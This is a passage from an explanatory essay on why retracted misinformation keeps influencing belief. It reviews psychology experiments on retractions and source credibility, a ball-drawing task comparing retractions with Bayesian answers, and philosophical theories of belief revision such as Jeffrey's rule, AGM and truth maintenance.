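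In the second experiment, 68 students therefore rated the credibility of each message while reading. This time the experiment also measured reliance when students were never told the misinformation. It averaged 3.13, against 4.93 when they were told it and it was not retracted. Reliance after a retraction was 5.24 if the source was trustworthy and 5.88 if not. This difference was not significant, so the main result of the first experiment did not replicate. Residual influence works out at about 1.17 and 1.53, which means that neither retraction reduced reliance. Ecker and Antonio suspect that rating every message made students unusually sceptical of the retractions.

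The result that fits the model worst comes from 23 students who gave the trustworthy source's retraction the highest possible credibility rating. Their average reliance on the claim was still 4.83, a residual influence of about 0.94. In the worked example, a reader with that much residual influence would have to give B a reliability of only about 0.07, which is far too low to match the students' ratings. Ecker and Antonio rightly take this as evidence against O'Rear and Radvansky's suggestion that the effect arises only in people who don't believe the retraction.

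It is not strong evidence, though. With 23 people, the confidence interval for the score runs from 3.77 to 5.89, so the true residual influence could be well under half. Students who chose the top of the four-point scale may have meant "nothing wrong with this message" rather than "certainly true", and some of them may have given the original claim the same rating.

Other results on the retractor's credibility are just as mixed. Ecker and Antonio report that Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the retractor's credibility on continued influence. In *Vaccination against misinformation*, belief in the misinformation predicted people's reliance on it, but belief in the retraction did not. By contrast, the Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* summarizes four experiments by Sanna and Lagnado in which people were sensitive to the reliability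 of both the original source and the retractor. Sanna and colleagues write that the claim continued to influence people when the retractor seemed less reliable than the accuser, and that people were more likely to discount it when the retractor seemed more reliable.

In the waterworks experiment, the accuser's and the retractor's credibility also mattered about equally, but only if readers knew about it beforehand. This clearly departs from the model, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whatever order the information comes in. Learning afterwards that the accuser was an unreliable blogger should have had the same effect as knowing it beforehand.

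### Trust in the person who was wrong

In the network, a denial lowers both belief in the claim and trust in the person who made it. Westbrook, Wegener and Susmann (2023) found this pattern in *Mechanisms in continued influence*. When a new source labelled misinformation as false, people thought less of the original source, and those who thought less of the original source also believed the misinformation less.

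The correlation alone doesn't show which change caused the other. People may stop believing a claim for some other reason and then think worse of whoever made it. In their second study, Westbrook and colleagues therefore attacked the source directly, which reduced belief further. Their preregistered third study replicated the earlier results with a new method. Changing people's trust in a source thus seems to change what they believe, as the network implies.

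Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, compared discrediting the source of misinformation with correcting the claim. Discrediting the source reduced reliance on the misinformation, but correcting the claim reduced it more, and doing both worked best. Pointing out either a conflict of interest or a poor track record worked, although a poor track record was less effective against a media outlet than against a person.

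The worked example can reproduce this order. If an attack lowers A's reliability from 0.8 to 0.6, belief in the claim falls from 0.69 to 0.50. B's denial alone brings it to 0.43, and the two together bring it to 0.25. In the model, combining any useful attack with any useful denial lowers belief more than either does alone. Whether the denial lowers belief more than the attack depends entirely on the numbers. An attack that lowered A's reliability to 0.3 would bring belief down to 0.32, which is lower than the denial alone brings it.

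Belief and trust do not always change together as closely as the network requires. *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports that people updated their beliefs in a nearly Bayesian way after fact-checks, but their trust in news sources changed less readily. People who updated one also tended to update the other. However, partisan cues about the source interfered with updating trust, while politically charged content interfered with updating beliefs. It is hard to see why different things would disrupt the two if both came from a single calculation.

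### Can the model explain any result?

The same calculation can justify almost any outcome of a correction, depending on what the reader thinks of B. In the table, the prior is 0.2 and belief after A's report is 0.69.

| What the reader thinks of B | Belief after B's denial | r |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at random | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Reliable with probability 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Reliable with probability 0.8 | 0.20 | 0 |
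| Reliable with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Truthful with probability 0.3, otherwise says the opposite of the truth | 0.84 | 1.30 |

A correction can thus fail, work partly, work fully, overshoot or backfire, and we can call any of these results rational by choosing a suitable reliability afterwards. Assumptions about how B depends on A give us even more freedom. Because this explanation can fit every possible result, it doesn't explain why a particular one occurred.

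People do sometimes seem to treat a distrusted speaker's word as evidence for the opposite, as in the last row. Collins and colleagues had 91 people rate a claim on a scale from 0 to 10, first on its own and then as the words of a particular speaker. Reliable speakers, such as a nurse talking about cough remedies, raised ratings by 1.9 points on average, while unreliable ones, such as a drug addict on the same subject, lowered them by 0.72. If unreliable speakers answered at random, their word should not have changed the ratings. However, participants may have assumed at first that the claim came from the researchers, and lost this reason for believing it when they learned who had made it.

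Researchers can answer this objection by measuring perceived reliability before the correction, calculating what each person ought to believe, and comparing that with what they do believe. Some predictions made this way have failed. Madsen and colleagues' model implied that belief would stay above its starting level, but participants' belief fell below it. The source-reliability account is therefore testable, but invoking distrust only after seeing the result does not test it.

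Measuring beforehand is difficult. Sanna and colleagues first asked about reliability before the story, but at every stage they asked what a reliable or unreliable prosecutor would say only after participants had stated their belief in the bribe. Participants could have chosen answers that made their beliefs look consistent, a concern Ecker and Antonio also have about their own first experiment. Few people have a ready answer when asked how often an unreliable prosecutor would accuse an innocent man.

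People also don't always make full use of what they know about a source. In experiments by Vidal-Perez, Dolan and colleagues, participants learned which sources were biased, then had to interpret their feedback. They could tell biased sources from unbiased ones and adjusted for the bias, but not enough, so some of it still affected their beliefs. After dealing with biased sources, they also mistook unbiased ones for biased. A person's stated trust in a source may therefore be accurate without predicting how far she will discount what it says. Experimenters can at least remove uncertainty about the right answer by setting a source's reliability themselves, for instance by telling participants exactly how often it answers at random.

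## Retractions compared with an exact Bayesian answer

With a news story, a reader who reasonably doubts a retraction can end up with the same belief as one who trusts it but adjusts too little. If the reader whose belief had risen to 0.69 after A's report gives B a reliability of 0.5, B's denial has a likelihood ratio of one third and she should end at 0.43. A second reader, also at 0.69, thinks B is as reliable as A, at 0.8, so for him the ratio is one ninth and he should return to 0.2. If he treats it as one third, he also ends at 0.43. Only the second reader has made a mistake, but an experimenter who doesn't know how much each of them trusts B can't tell them apart.

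In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) avoid this problem with a task whose right answer does not depend on trust. Participants guess the colour of a hidden ball from draws with known probabilities, and sometimes learn that an earlier draw was uninformative.

### The box

At the start of each round, the computer picks a "truth ball", which is blue or yellow with equal probability, and puts it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. It then draws balls from the box, putting each one back before the next draw. Participants see the colour of each ball but not whether it is the truth ball or noise. After every step they report how likely the truth ball is to be blue or yellow.

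A round has up to four steps, and the first two are always draws. At each later step, the computer either draws again or checks an earlier draw, with equal probability. A check picks one of the earlier draws at random and reveals whether it was the truth ball or noise. Revealing the truth ball settles the question and ends the round, while revealing noise counts as a retraction.

Suppose the first draw is blue. Three of the five balls are blue if the truth ball is blue, and two if it is yellow, so the likelihood ratio is (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. The odds of blue rise from 1 to 1.5, so belief in blue rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A second blue draw raises the odds to 2.25 and belief to about 0.69.

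A check then reveals that one of the two draws was noise. If the truth ball is yellow, any blue draw must be noise, so this result had a probability of 1. If the truth ball is blue, two of the three blue balls are noise, so the probability was 2/3. The likelihood ratio is 2/3, and the odds fall to 2.25 × 2/3 = 1.5, which brings belief back to 0.6. A new yellow draw would have a likelihood ratio of (2/5)/(3/5), which is also 2/3, so participants should respond to the retraction as they would to a new yellow draw.

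This works only because the computer picks the draw to check at random. If it instead always revealed a noise draw when there was one, the right belief after two blue draws and a retraction of one of them would be 0.67, not 0.6. The other draw becomes more credible, because if both had been noise, the computer might have named that one instead. Residual influence would be about 0.72 even if people reasoned without error. Fact-checkers who look for false claims are more like a computer that targets noise, which is another reason continued influence outside the laboratory may be rational. Gonçalves and colleagues make the same general point, and report that results from an ongoing version with targeted retractions are largely consistent with their main ones.

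### Participants and payment

The main version had 366 participants, 211 from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2020 and 155 from the recruitment site Prolific in 2024. Each played 32 rounds without feedback. Five variants brought the total to 1,212 people.

At the end, the computer picked one report at random to determine the participant's payment, which was either $12 or $6 in 2020 and either $13 or $7 in 2024. The chance of the higher payment was 1 minus the squared error of that report. For example, someone who reported 0.6 for blue had an 84% chance if the truth ball was blue and a 64% chance if it was yellow. Under this rule people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

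However, the rule barely penalizes small errors. A report 4 percentage points from the right answer lowers the expected payment by about one cent. The same rule applied to retractions and new draws, so the small penalty can't by itself explain a difference between them, but participants had little financial reason to work hard on a message they found difficult.

In a preregistration called *Learning* (2020), the researchers predicted that retractions would cause more mistakes than equivalent new information. They added their formal hypothesis about complexity later and did not preregister the 2024 experiments.

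### How far beliefs moved

A new draw moved beliefs by 7.4 percentage points on average. A retraction moved them about half as far, 3.7 points less than an equivalent new draw. Measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which a given piece of evidence should always move belief by the same amount), retractions moved beliefs about 55% less.

After a retraction, beliefs were also still an average of 3.2 points away from where they would have been without the retracted draw. Dividing this by 7.4 gives a residual influence of roughly 0.43, and the log-odds figures give 0.54. The 2017 meta-analysis of corrections implied similar values, but this may be a coincidence because the tasks are so different.

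An earlier version of the paper, *Learning versus Unlearning*, put the shortfall at about a third. In the final version, the 2020 and 2024 samples give almost identical estimates, so the figure probably changed because of the analysis and not the new participants. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

A 2024 draft by Gonçalves and colleagues gives the average belief after each sequence of draws. Here are the results for the example above.

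| What participants saw | Correct belief in blue | Average belief in blue |
|---|---|---|
| One blue draw | 60% | 57.1% |
| Two blue draws | 69.2% | 64.6% |
| Two blue draws, one then retracted | 60% | 61.2% |
| Two blue draws, then a yellow one | 60% | 59.0% |

The yellow draw lowered belief by 5.5 points, and the retraction lowered it by 3.4 points. Residual influence is about 0.55, given that belief was 57.1% among participants who had seen only one blue draw.

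In the third row, participants ended about one point from the Bayesian answer because they reacted too weakly to the blue draws and then too weakly to the retraction, and the two errors largely cancelled out. Being close to the Bayesian answer therefore doesn't show that they handled the retraction well, so the study also compares people's beliefs after a retraction with their beliefs in equivalent situations.

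### Ruling out ordinary biases

People depart from Bayes' rule in many ways unrelated to retractions. A cautious person might always report 0.57 when the correct probability is 0.6, and 0.65 when it is 0.69. Gonçalves and colleagues call people quasi-Bayesian if their reports are distorted consistently, so that a higher correct probability always produces a higher report.

Their Proposition 1 states that quasi-Bayesians will report the same belief after a retraction as they would if they had never seen the retracted draw, or if they had seen a new draw of the opposite colour instead of the retraction. The correct probability is the same in all three cases, and quasi-Bayesians' reports depend only on that probability. Participants' reports differed, so no model in this class fits the data unless it treats retractions as different in kind from draws.

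The proposition is less decisive than it sounds, because participants were not quasi-Bayesian even without retractions. Their average belief in blue was 65% after two blue draws and 76% after blue, yellow, blue, blue, although the correct answer is 69% both times. Gonçalves and colleagues reply that the argument still holds if people's distortions also depend on the earlier draws. This seems right for comparisons of a retraction with a new draw at the same point in the same sequence. It is less clear for comparisons of people who saw a retraction with people who never saw the retracted draw, because the second group saw a shorter sequence.

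The most obvious rival explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who leans towards blue might resist the retraction of a blue draw. The table shows the study's regression estimates of how much weight participants gave to each kind of evidence. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 for every kind.

| Kind of evidence | Against current belief | For current belief |
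|---|---|---|
| New draw | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| Retraction | 0.39 | 0.24 |

A retraction supports someone's current belief when it removes evidence against that belief. Participants showed confirmation bias for new draws, but they gave the least weight to retractions that supported their current belief, so they were not simply defending it.

The table also shows that some of the gap between retractions and new draws comes from overreaction to new draws. After blue, yellow, blue, a fourth draw that was also blue took average belief in blue to 76%, while a retraction of the yellow draw took it to 63%. The right answer in both cases is 69%, so average belief was too high after the new draw and too low, by a similar amount, after the retraction. Comparing retractions only with new draws can therefore overstate how much people underreact to retractions.

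### Information about information

Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are less effective because they are more complex. A blue draw is direct evidence about the truth ball, but learning that a draw was noise is informative about the truth ball only when combined with the colour of that draw. Participants then have to consider how likely the news would be in each of two hypothetical cases, as in the calculation above. Earlier research found that people often make mistakes in this kind of reasoning, for instance in voting and auctions.

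The study includes a simple model of how difficulty could reduce updating. People form a noisy impression of how strong a piece of evidence is, and the noisier the impression, the less they rely on it:

weight = 1 / (1 + n/(s × T))

Here n is the noise in each impression, T is the number of impressions a person forms, which grows with thinking time, and s is how much the strength of evidence generally varies. If n/T equals s, the evidence gets half its proper weight. A harder message has a larger n, so it gets less weight unless the person spends much more time on it.

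If this is right, responses to retractions should be slower, less accurate and more variable, and they were. Participants took 6% to 9% longer to respond than in the comparison cases, or less than a second on an average of 8.8 seconds. Their reports were 1.1 percentage points further from the right answer than after an equivalent draw, and 2.8 points further than without the retracted draw. After a retraction, the same person's reports also varied more across rounds with equivalent evidence.

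The loss of accuracy adds little support for the explanation, because people who underreact to a message will often end up further from the right answer, whatever makes them underreact. The extra time and variability are better evidence, though the extra time is small.

Retracting the latest draw should be easier to handle, because participants can return to the belief they held one step earlier. For these retractions, the shortfall compared with a new draw was 35% to 40%, down from 50% to 55% for all retractions. In the averages from the 2024 draft by Gonçalves and colleagues, participants who saw blue, then yellow, and then learned that the yellow draw was noise gave blue 57.0%, almost exactly what they gave it after a single blue draw. If the yellow draw had come first, they gave blue only 53.0%, although the evidence was the same. Residual influence was about 0.01 in the first case and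 0.46 in the second, or −0.07 and 0.24 with the colours swapped. A bare retraction can therefore work completely, at least on average, when people only have to return to an earlier belief.

Participants also reacted less to a new draw after a retraction than after an equivalent draw, and they took longer and were less accurate. This fits the complexity explanation, because someone unsure what to believe after a retraction will also find it harder to interpret the next draw.

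One variant fits the complexity explanation less well. Its 150 participants saw a single draw and then either another draw or a retraction. After a retraction they knew nothing about the truth ball, so the right answer was the 50% they had started with. This should be about the easiest possible retraction, yet the shortfall was similar to that in the main version. Gonçalves and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions directly, because a retraction's effect depends on the preceding draws. Still, if complexity were the whole explanation, one would expect a clearly smaller shortfall.

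### Other explanations

Misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain the results. The effect was no weaker among the 60% or so of participants who answered all the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt. It was also about as strong in people with better quantitative skills and in the second half of the rounds.

Some participants may have doubted what the computer told them. But the effect remained among those who correctly reported certainty when a check revealed the truth ball, and who therefore presumably believed the checks.

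People might also find it hard to abandon evidence they have already used. In the firefighter experiments, participants who wrote an explanation kept more of a discredited belief. Stating a probability early in a round might have a similar effect, so 204 people reported their beliefs only at the end of each round. The shortfall was the same, so stating a probability earlier does not appear to cause it.

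Forgetting can't explain the main result, because all the draws stayed on the screen. Another 164 people, who saw only the latest message, gave less accurate and more variable reports, but the shortfall did not change significantly. The effect also appeared in a variant where even a draw confirmed as genuine left some doubt about the answer.

A simpler possibility is that people hear "noise", conclude that the message contains no information, and leave their estimate unchanged. Doing this about half the time would produce both the average shortfall and the greater variability, but it would not easily explain the longer response times, because ignoring a message should be quick. In one variant, 164 participants were told outright that a noise ball was uninformative and that they should ignore having seen it. This did not significantly reduce the shortfall, perhaps because people still had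 to work out what they would have believed without the draw.

About 70% of participants individually reacted less to retractions than to equivalent draws, although the estimates for individuals are noisy. Participants also seemed largely unaware of their difficulty with retractions. Those in the 2024 sample rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and their ratings were only about two points lower after a retraction than after an equivalent draw.

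### What the ball task leaves out

By design, the task requires no memory, gives participants no reason to prefer blue, and involves no story with a missing cause. The result therefore shows that people can underreact to retractions without these three factors. All three may matter more in news stories, so the result does not establish how much complexity contributes to continued influence there.

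The task is closer to the debriefing experiments than to the warehouse fire, because learning that a draw was noise discredits the evidence without contradicting the conclusion. The complexity explanation therefore applies less clearly to the warehouse story, where the correction is itself direct evidence. The explanation does predict that contradicting a claim will work better than only discrediting the evidence for it, if the two corrections are equally strong, and Gonçalves and colleagues recommend direct evidence for this reason. Studies have found that correcting a claim works better than discrediting its source, as the explanation predicts, but nobody made sure that the two messages were equally strong.

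### Bayes' rule as a standard and as a description

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to the ball task, so participants' departures from it are errors by that standard. It may still be rational for people to keep relying on a retracted claim from a news story, but the errors in the ball task weaken the argument that they must have some reason to doubt the retraction.

Bayes' rule does not accurately describe how people reason here, even after allowing for general caution or overconfidence. The complexity model keeps part of the rule, since people who know that their impression of the evidence is noisy are right to rely on it less. But such a model has to include how difficult a message is to use, as well as how strong and trustworthy it is.

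Leaving out difficulty can lead researchers to overestimate how much a reader distrusts a retraction. In the earlier example, a reader learns that A never looked in the closet, and gives A only a 5% chance of having told the truth. Her belief in the claim should fall to 0.24. If she gives the retraction half its proper weight in log-odds, her belief falls only to 0.46. A researcher who assumed she followed Bayes' rule would conclude she still gave A a 32% chance of having told the truth.

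## What it would mean to reverse a change of belief

In the ball task, a retraction should restore the probability that participants would have reported without the retracted draw. A false claim in a news story changes more than one probability. It can also change what people conclude, how they feel and what they do, and a correction may reverse only some of these changes.

### Four things a correction might restore

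Suppose a shopkeeper buys her paper from the warehouse in the fire story. She reads that the closet contained paint and gas, and concludes that the owner was careless and that his insurer should refuse to pay. She gets angry with him and switches to another supplier. A week later she reads that the closet was empty.

The correction may restore her belief about the closet without changing the conclusions she drew when she thought it held paint. She now says there was no paint, but still thinks the insurer should refuse to pay. Many participants in Johnson and Seifert's experiments were in roughly this position.

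She may instead be left with a belief echo. In that case she revises her conclusions too, and agrees that the owner took proper care and deserves his money, but she still dislikes him.

Finally, she may lose her dislike too but still be worse off. She may have signed a year's contract with the new supplier, and the owner, short of customers, may have closed the warehouse. Her beliefs and feelings are then what they would have been if she had never read the report, but her circumstances are not. She may have made no mistake, because it is reasonable to act on a credible report. Undoing this harm takes money or a new contract, and more evidence about the closet won't help.

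The four do not always recover in this order. For example, a court can make the insurer pay while the insurer still suspects the owner. But a correction can restore any one of them without restoring the next, so it is incomplete to say that a correction worked without saying what it restored. Theories of rational belief mostly concern the first two, the belief and the conclusions that depend on it.

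### What a Bayesian cannot unlearn

Bayesians usually update by conditionalization. Someone who becomes certain of the evidence E, and learns nothing else, should set her new probability for any hypothesis H to her old probability for H given E:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

If H is E itself, the result is 1. The probability of E then stays at 1 whatever she learns next, as long as she gave the new evidence a probability above 0, so ordinary conditionalization can never remove a certainty.

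Whether this matters depends on what the shopkeeper treats as evidence. If she conditionalizes on "there was paint in the closet", no later report can make her doubt it. If she conditionalizes on "the investigator reported paint", her certainty is harmless, because it will always be true that he reported it. In the earlier example, the reader's belief in the claim falls almost to where it started when she learns that the source never looked in the closet. This new information cancels the report's force as evidence without making her unlearn anything, so she remains certain that the source made the report.

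A Bayesian who accepts a retraction can thus hold the same beliefs about the fire as a reader who never heard the retracted claim, and still differ from him on other questions. She will trust the investigator less, and she can explain why the neighbours are angry with the owner. It makes little sense to require that a correction make their beliefs match on every subject.

Some philosophers have extended conditionalization to evidence that had a probability of 0, and this extension can remove certainties. It requires further assumptions because the formula above would divide by zero.

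People who are only nearly certain can change their minds by following Bayes' rule, but it takes a lot of evidence. Brody (2022), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, models a person choosing between options 0 and 1. The person sees a signal equal to the right option's number plus random noise. In one example the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the signal is 0.73, which strongly favours option 1. Someone who gave option 0 a probability of 50% should now give it 0.3%, while someone who began 99.9999% sure of option 0 should still be 99.97% sure. A second, independent signal of the same strength would lower this to about 91%, and a third to about 3%. This person looks closed-minded after one or two corrections, despite following Bayes' rule.

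### Uncertain evidence

Evidence does not always make anything certain. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, gives the example of glimpsing a patch of colour in poor light, which might make someone think it twice as likely to be green as blue. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The experience directly changes the probabilities of some set of alternatives B₁, B₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Everything else then follows:

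P_new(A) = P_old(A | B₁) × P_new(B₁) + P_old(A | B₂) × P_new(B₂) + …

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks the insurer will refuse to pay with probability 0.9 if carelessly stored goods fed the fire, and 0.1 if they did not. She gives careless storage a probability of 0.2, so her probability of a refusal is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The report raises the probability of careless storage to 0.69, and that of a refusal to about 0.65. If a correction then returns the probability of careless storage to 0.2, the probability of a refusal returns to exactly 0.26. Jeffrey's rule leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, so as long as no alternative has gone to 0, it allows a complete reversal of the belief and everything she inferred from it.

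But the rule takes the new probabilities of the alternatives as given, so it does not determine whether a correction should return the probability of careless storage to 0.2. In 2009 Jonathan Weisberg also argued that the rule gives the wrong answer when a correction undermines the earlier evidence.

*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber, 2014) puts numbers on Weisberg's example. Sophia starts with a probability of 0.1 that a sock is red. The sock looks red to her, and her probability rises to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes all socks look red, so her probability should go back to 0.1.

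If she followed Jeffrey's rule with the alternatives "red" and "not red", learning about the lighting leaves her probability that the sock is red at 0.9. Before she looked, the lighting and the colour of the sock were independent for her, meaning that learning about one would not have changed her view of the other. The rule preserves probabilities conditional on each alternative, a property philosophers call rigidity. The lighting is therefore still as probable given a red sock as given any other sock, so the two are still independent.

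The same argument applies to retractions. If the report directly raises the shopkeeper's probability for "careless storage", as opposed to "some other cause", from 0.2 to 0.69, it will stay at 0.69 when she learns that the investigator was guessing. The report's residual influence is then 1, meaning that none of its effect has been undone, even though she has broken no rule.

### Replies to Weisberg

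Huber replies that the example leaves out something Sophia ought to know. If looking changes only her probabilities for "red" and "not red", she doesn't know that the change came from seeing the sock. As far as she can tell, it might be a lapse of rationality, so she has no reason to care about the lighting. If she does know that she saw the sock, the experience also changes her beliefs about combinations of colour and lighting, so those combinations belong among the alternatives.

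For example, suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the investigator is reliable, as with source A earlier. Suppose also that he guesses if he is not reliable.

| Alternative | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Careless storage, investigator reliable | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Careless storage, investigator guessing | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Another cause, investigator reliable | 0.64 | 0 |
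| Another cause, investigator guessing | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Her probability for careless storage again rises from 0.2 to 0.69, allowing for rounding. But if she now learns that he was guessing, only the second and fourth rows remain. Careless storage makes up a fifth of their total, so her probability returns to 0.2. Two people can be equally confident in a claim and respond to the same retraction in opposite ways, depending on whether each still connects the belief to its source.

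Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also holds that the rule works once one chooses the proper alternatives. Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, holds that an experience first changes some probabilities directly, and the rule then spreads the change to others. The direct change can make two previously independent propositions dependent, even though the rule cannot. Miller also notes that Jeffrey regarded rigidity as a condition for using his rule, so on Jeffrey's view the rule may not apply to Sophia.

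Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and proposes a different rule, on which the evidence an experience provides depends on the circumstances. If the lighting is normal, the evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, there is no evidence about the colour. This seems to describe testimony well too, since a report is evidence about the closet only if the reporter looked. Huber objects that the new rule is only a special case of Jeffrey's, with a particular choice of alternatives.

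These replies show that Jeffrey's rule is compatible with undermining, but someone still has to do the difficult part, which is choosing the alternatives and their new probabilities. Miller points out that even this is harder than it looks. If a ball is red with probability 0.7 and spherical with probability 0.9, the probability that it is both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and the rule doesn't determine the exact value.

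Using a safer kind of evidence may not help either. Sophia could update on "the sock looks red" instead of "the sock is red", but Gallow describes a drug that makes people bad judges of how things look to them. A person can also misremember what the investigator reported, so even "he reported paint" is not always safe to treat as certain.

### Giving up a belief in the AGM theory

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs without probabilities, as a set of sentences K that contains everything that follows logically from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory has three operations. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as much else as necessary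 to stop p from following. Revision adds p and removes whatever contradicts it.

Contraction should not remove more than it has to, and AGM expresses this with the recovery postulate:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

The principle is that someone who gives up p and then accepts it again gets back all her original beliefs. This seems right for a person who thinks she has lost a dollar and then finds it in her pocket.

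The recovery postulate seems wrong in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says that the book is a novel, so the reader no longer believes that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source says that Cleopatra had a child. By the recovery postulate, the reader should again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although the reader's only evidence for them was a novel.

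*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* defends some form of the postulate, arguing that such counterexamples assume that the reasons for giving up the belief and for taking it back come from different sources. If the friend had instead said, "Sorry, I was thinking of another book," it would be reasonable to believe in the son and the daughter again.

Recovery concerns a belief that someone gives up and then regains, as when a newspaper withdraws a correct report by mistake and later reinstates it. When misinformation is corrected, the order is reversed, because a person first adds p to their beliefs K and then gives it up. This restores the original beliefs only if (K + p) ÷ p equals K, which the AGM postulates do not guarantee.

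Let p be "there was paint in the closet" and q be "the owner was careless". The shopkeeper starts with no opinion on either, but believes that if there was paint, the owner was careless. Adding p makes her believe q. When she gives up p, she has to allow for at least one possibility without paint. If she allows that, without paint, the owner could have been either careful or careless, she returns to her original beliefs. But the postulates also permit her to allow only for the possibility that there was no paint and the owner was careless. She then has no opinion about the paint but still believes the owner was careless, which looks a lot like continued influence.

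She could also give up too much. Under one extreme form of contraction, she would consider every situation without paint possible, including those without a fire, so she would also stop believing that there was a fire.

No rule that uses only the current belief set and the sentence to remove can always restore the original beliefs. A second customer, from long experience, already believed that the owner was careless and had no view about the paint. After the report, both customers believe p and q and everything that follows from them, so their belief sets are identical as far as these sentences go, and the rule has to treat them alike. But the first customer should end up with no opinion of the owner and the second should still think him careless, so the rule must give the wrong result for at least one of them. AGM can avoid this by giving the two customers different preferences about which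 beliefs to keep, but then those preferences must encode how each of them came to believe q.

### Keeping the reasons

One way to store that information is a belief base, a set containing only the beliefs that a person holds independently, with everything else derived from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds each belief independently. Bob derives his belief about her vote from two others, that the party will support the subsidy and that she will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

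If a belief base does not already imply a claim, adding the claim and then removing it always restores the original base. Any part of the enlarged base that does not imply the claim must leave out the claim itself, and the largest such part is the original base. The first customer's base starts as "if paint, then careless", gains "paint", and then loses it. She also stops believing that the owner was careless, because that belief depended on "paint".

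This fails if she has since come to hold the conclusion as a separate belief. The base then contains "the owner was careless", and removing the sentence about the paint leaves it in place. Anderson and colleagues described something similar in the firefighter experiments, where people's explanations no longer depended on the cases that had prompted them.

Computer scientists had already built programs that keep track of reasons. In Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, from 1979, every belief has one or more justifications, each listing the other beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" as long as at least one justification holds and "out" otherwise. The shopkeeper's beliefs would form a chain from the investigator's report to the paint, then to the owner's carelessness, and then to the insurer's refusal. If the report turns out to be worthless, the program follows the chain and marks each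 belief as out, unless something else supports it.

A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. For example, the system might accept the report unless there is a sign that the investigator was guessing. If it learns of such a sign, it drops the belief in the paint but keeps the fact that he reported it, much as a Bayesian does. The system also does not let beliefs support each other in a circle. Otherwise, "the owner was careless" and "he probably kept paint in there" could justify each other even after the system had rejected the report. It also keeps the justifications of beliefs it has dropped, so if the report turns out to be sound, it can restore the conclusions without deriving them again.

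All of this takes storage and computation. *Can we forget how we learned?* discusses a related choice in the theory of repeated revisions, between storing the full history of what one has learned and storing only one's current state of belief. Storing only the current state can require recording the strength of belief in every possible scenario, which may be infeasible. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM's operations are computationally intractable in the worst case, so large systems often have to rely on approximations.

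### Harman on forgotten reasons

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people do not keep such records and should not try to. Most people know the capital of Portugal but can't say where they learned it. If they had to give up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Keeping track of the grounds would fill a limited memory with details of little use, so it is reasonable to draw a conclusion, remember it and forget the grounds.

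Harman therefore rejected the rule that people should give up a belief whenever they have no justification for it in mind. He accepted a weaker rule, that they should give up a belief if they positively believe their reasons for it were bad. In his example, a student named Karen receives aptitude test scores that seem to show she has little talent for history. She had done well in a history course, so she concludes that the course must have been easy. Later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. If she realizes that the scores were her reason for thinking the course was easy, she should stop thinking so. If she has forgotten this, the news gives her no reason to reconsider.

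Harman applied this to the debriefing experiments. A participant who is told that she is good at recognizing suicide notes may remember times when she noticed that a friend was unhappy, and conclude that she is perceptive. When she learns that the score was false, she discards it. But the memories are real, and she may not know that she looked for them because of the score. On Harman's weaker rule, she can keep believing that she is perceptive without being irrational, even though a truth maintenance system with complete records would have withdrawn that belief.

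This probably doesn't excuse most participants. Harman's argument is about people who have forgotten their evidence, and the participants had seen theirs earlier in the same session. In the firefighter experiments, they also understood that the cases were invented. They may not have recognized the theory as a product of those cases, because by then it seemed plausible in itself, but they could easily have noticed that they had thought of it only after reading them. The excuse would be better for someone who learned of the deception years later.

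Even where the excuse works, it only clears the person of blame for keeping the belief. The belief is no better supported than before. The excuse also matters less when there are written records. If the insurer's file shows that he refused the claim because of the paint report, he can't reasonably let the refusal stand on the ground that he has forgotten why he refused.

Harman's rule suggests that a debriefing should tell people which of their beliefs came from the false information and how, because under the rule they are obliged to give up a belief only once they believe their reasons for it were bad. This may be part of why the process debriefing in the 1975 experiments mostly worked.

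### Three meanings of "irreversible"

The arguments support the view that a change of belief is irreversible, because no later evidence could undo it, in special cases but not in general. Under ordinary conditionalization, a person who becomes certain of something can never lose that certainty. This is harmful if she is certain of the false claim itself, but not if she is certain only that someone made it. The shopkeeper may also have lost her supplier for good, but that is a fact about her situation that no theory of belief could change.

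Reversal can instead be possible but difficult. Brody's nearly certain person needs three strong signals, while someone undecided needs one. Keeping a record of every reason takes up memory, which is why Harman thought people were right not to do it. The difficulty varies a lot, since an insurer with a filing system can trace his conclusions far more easily than a reader can.

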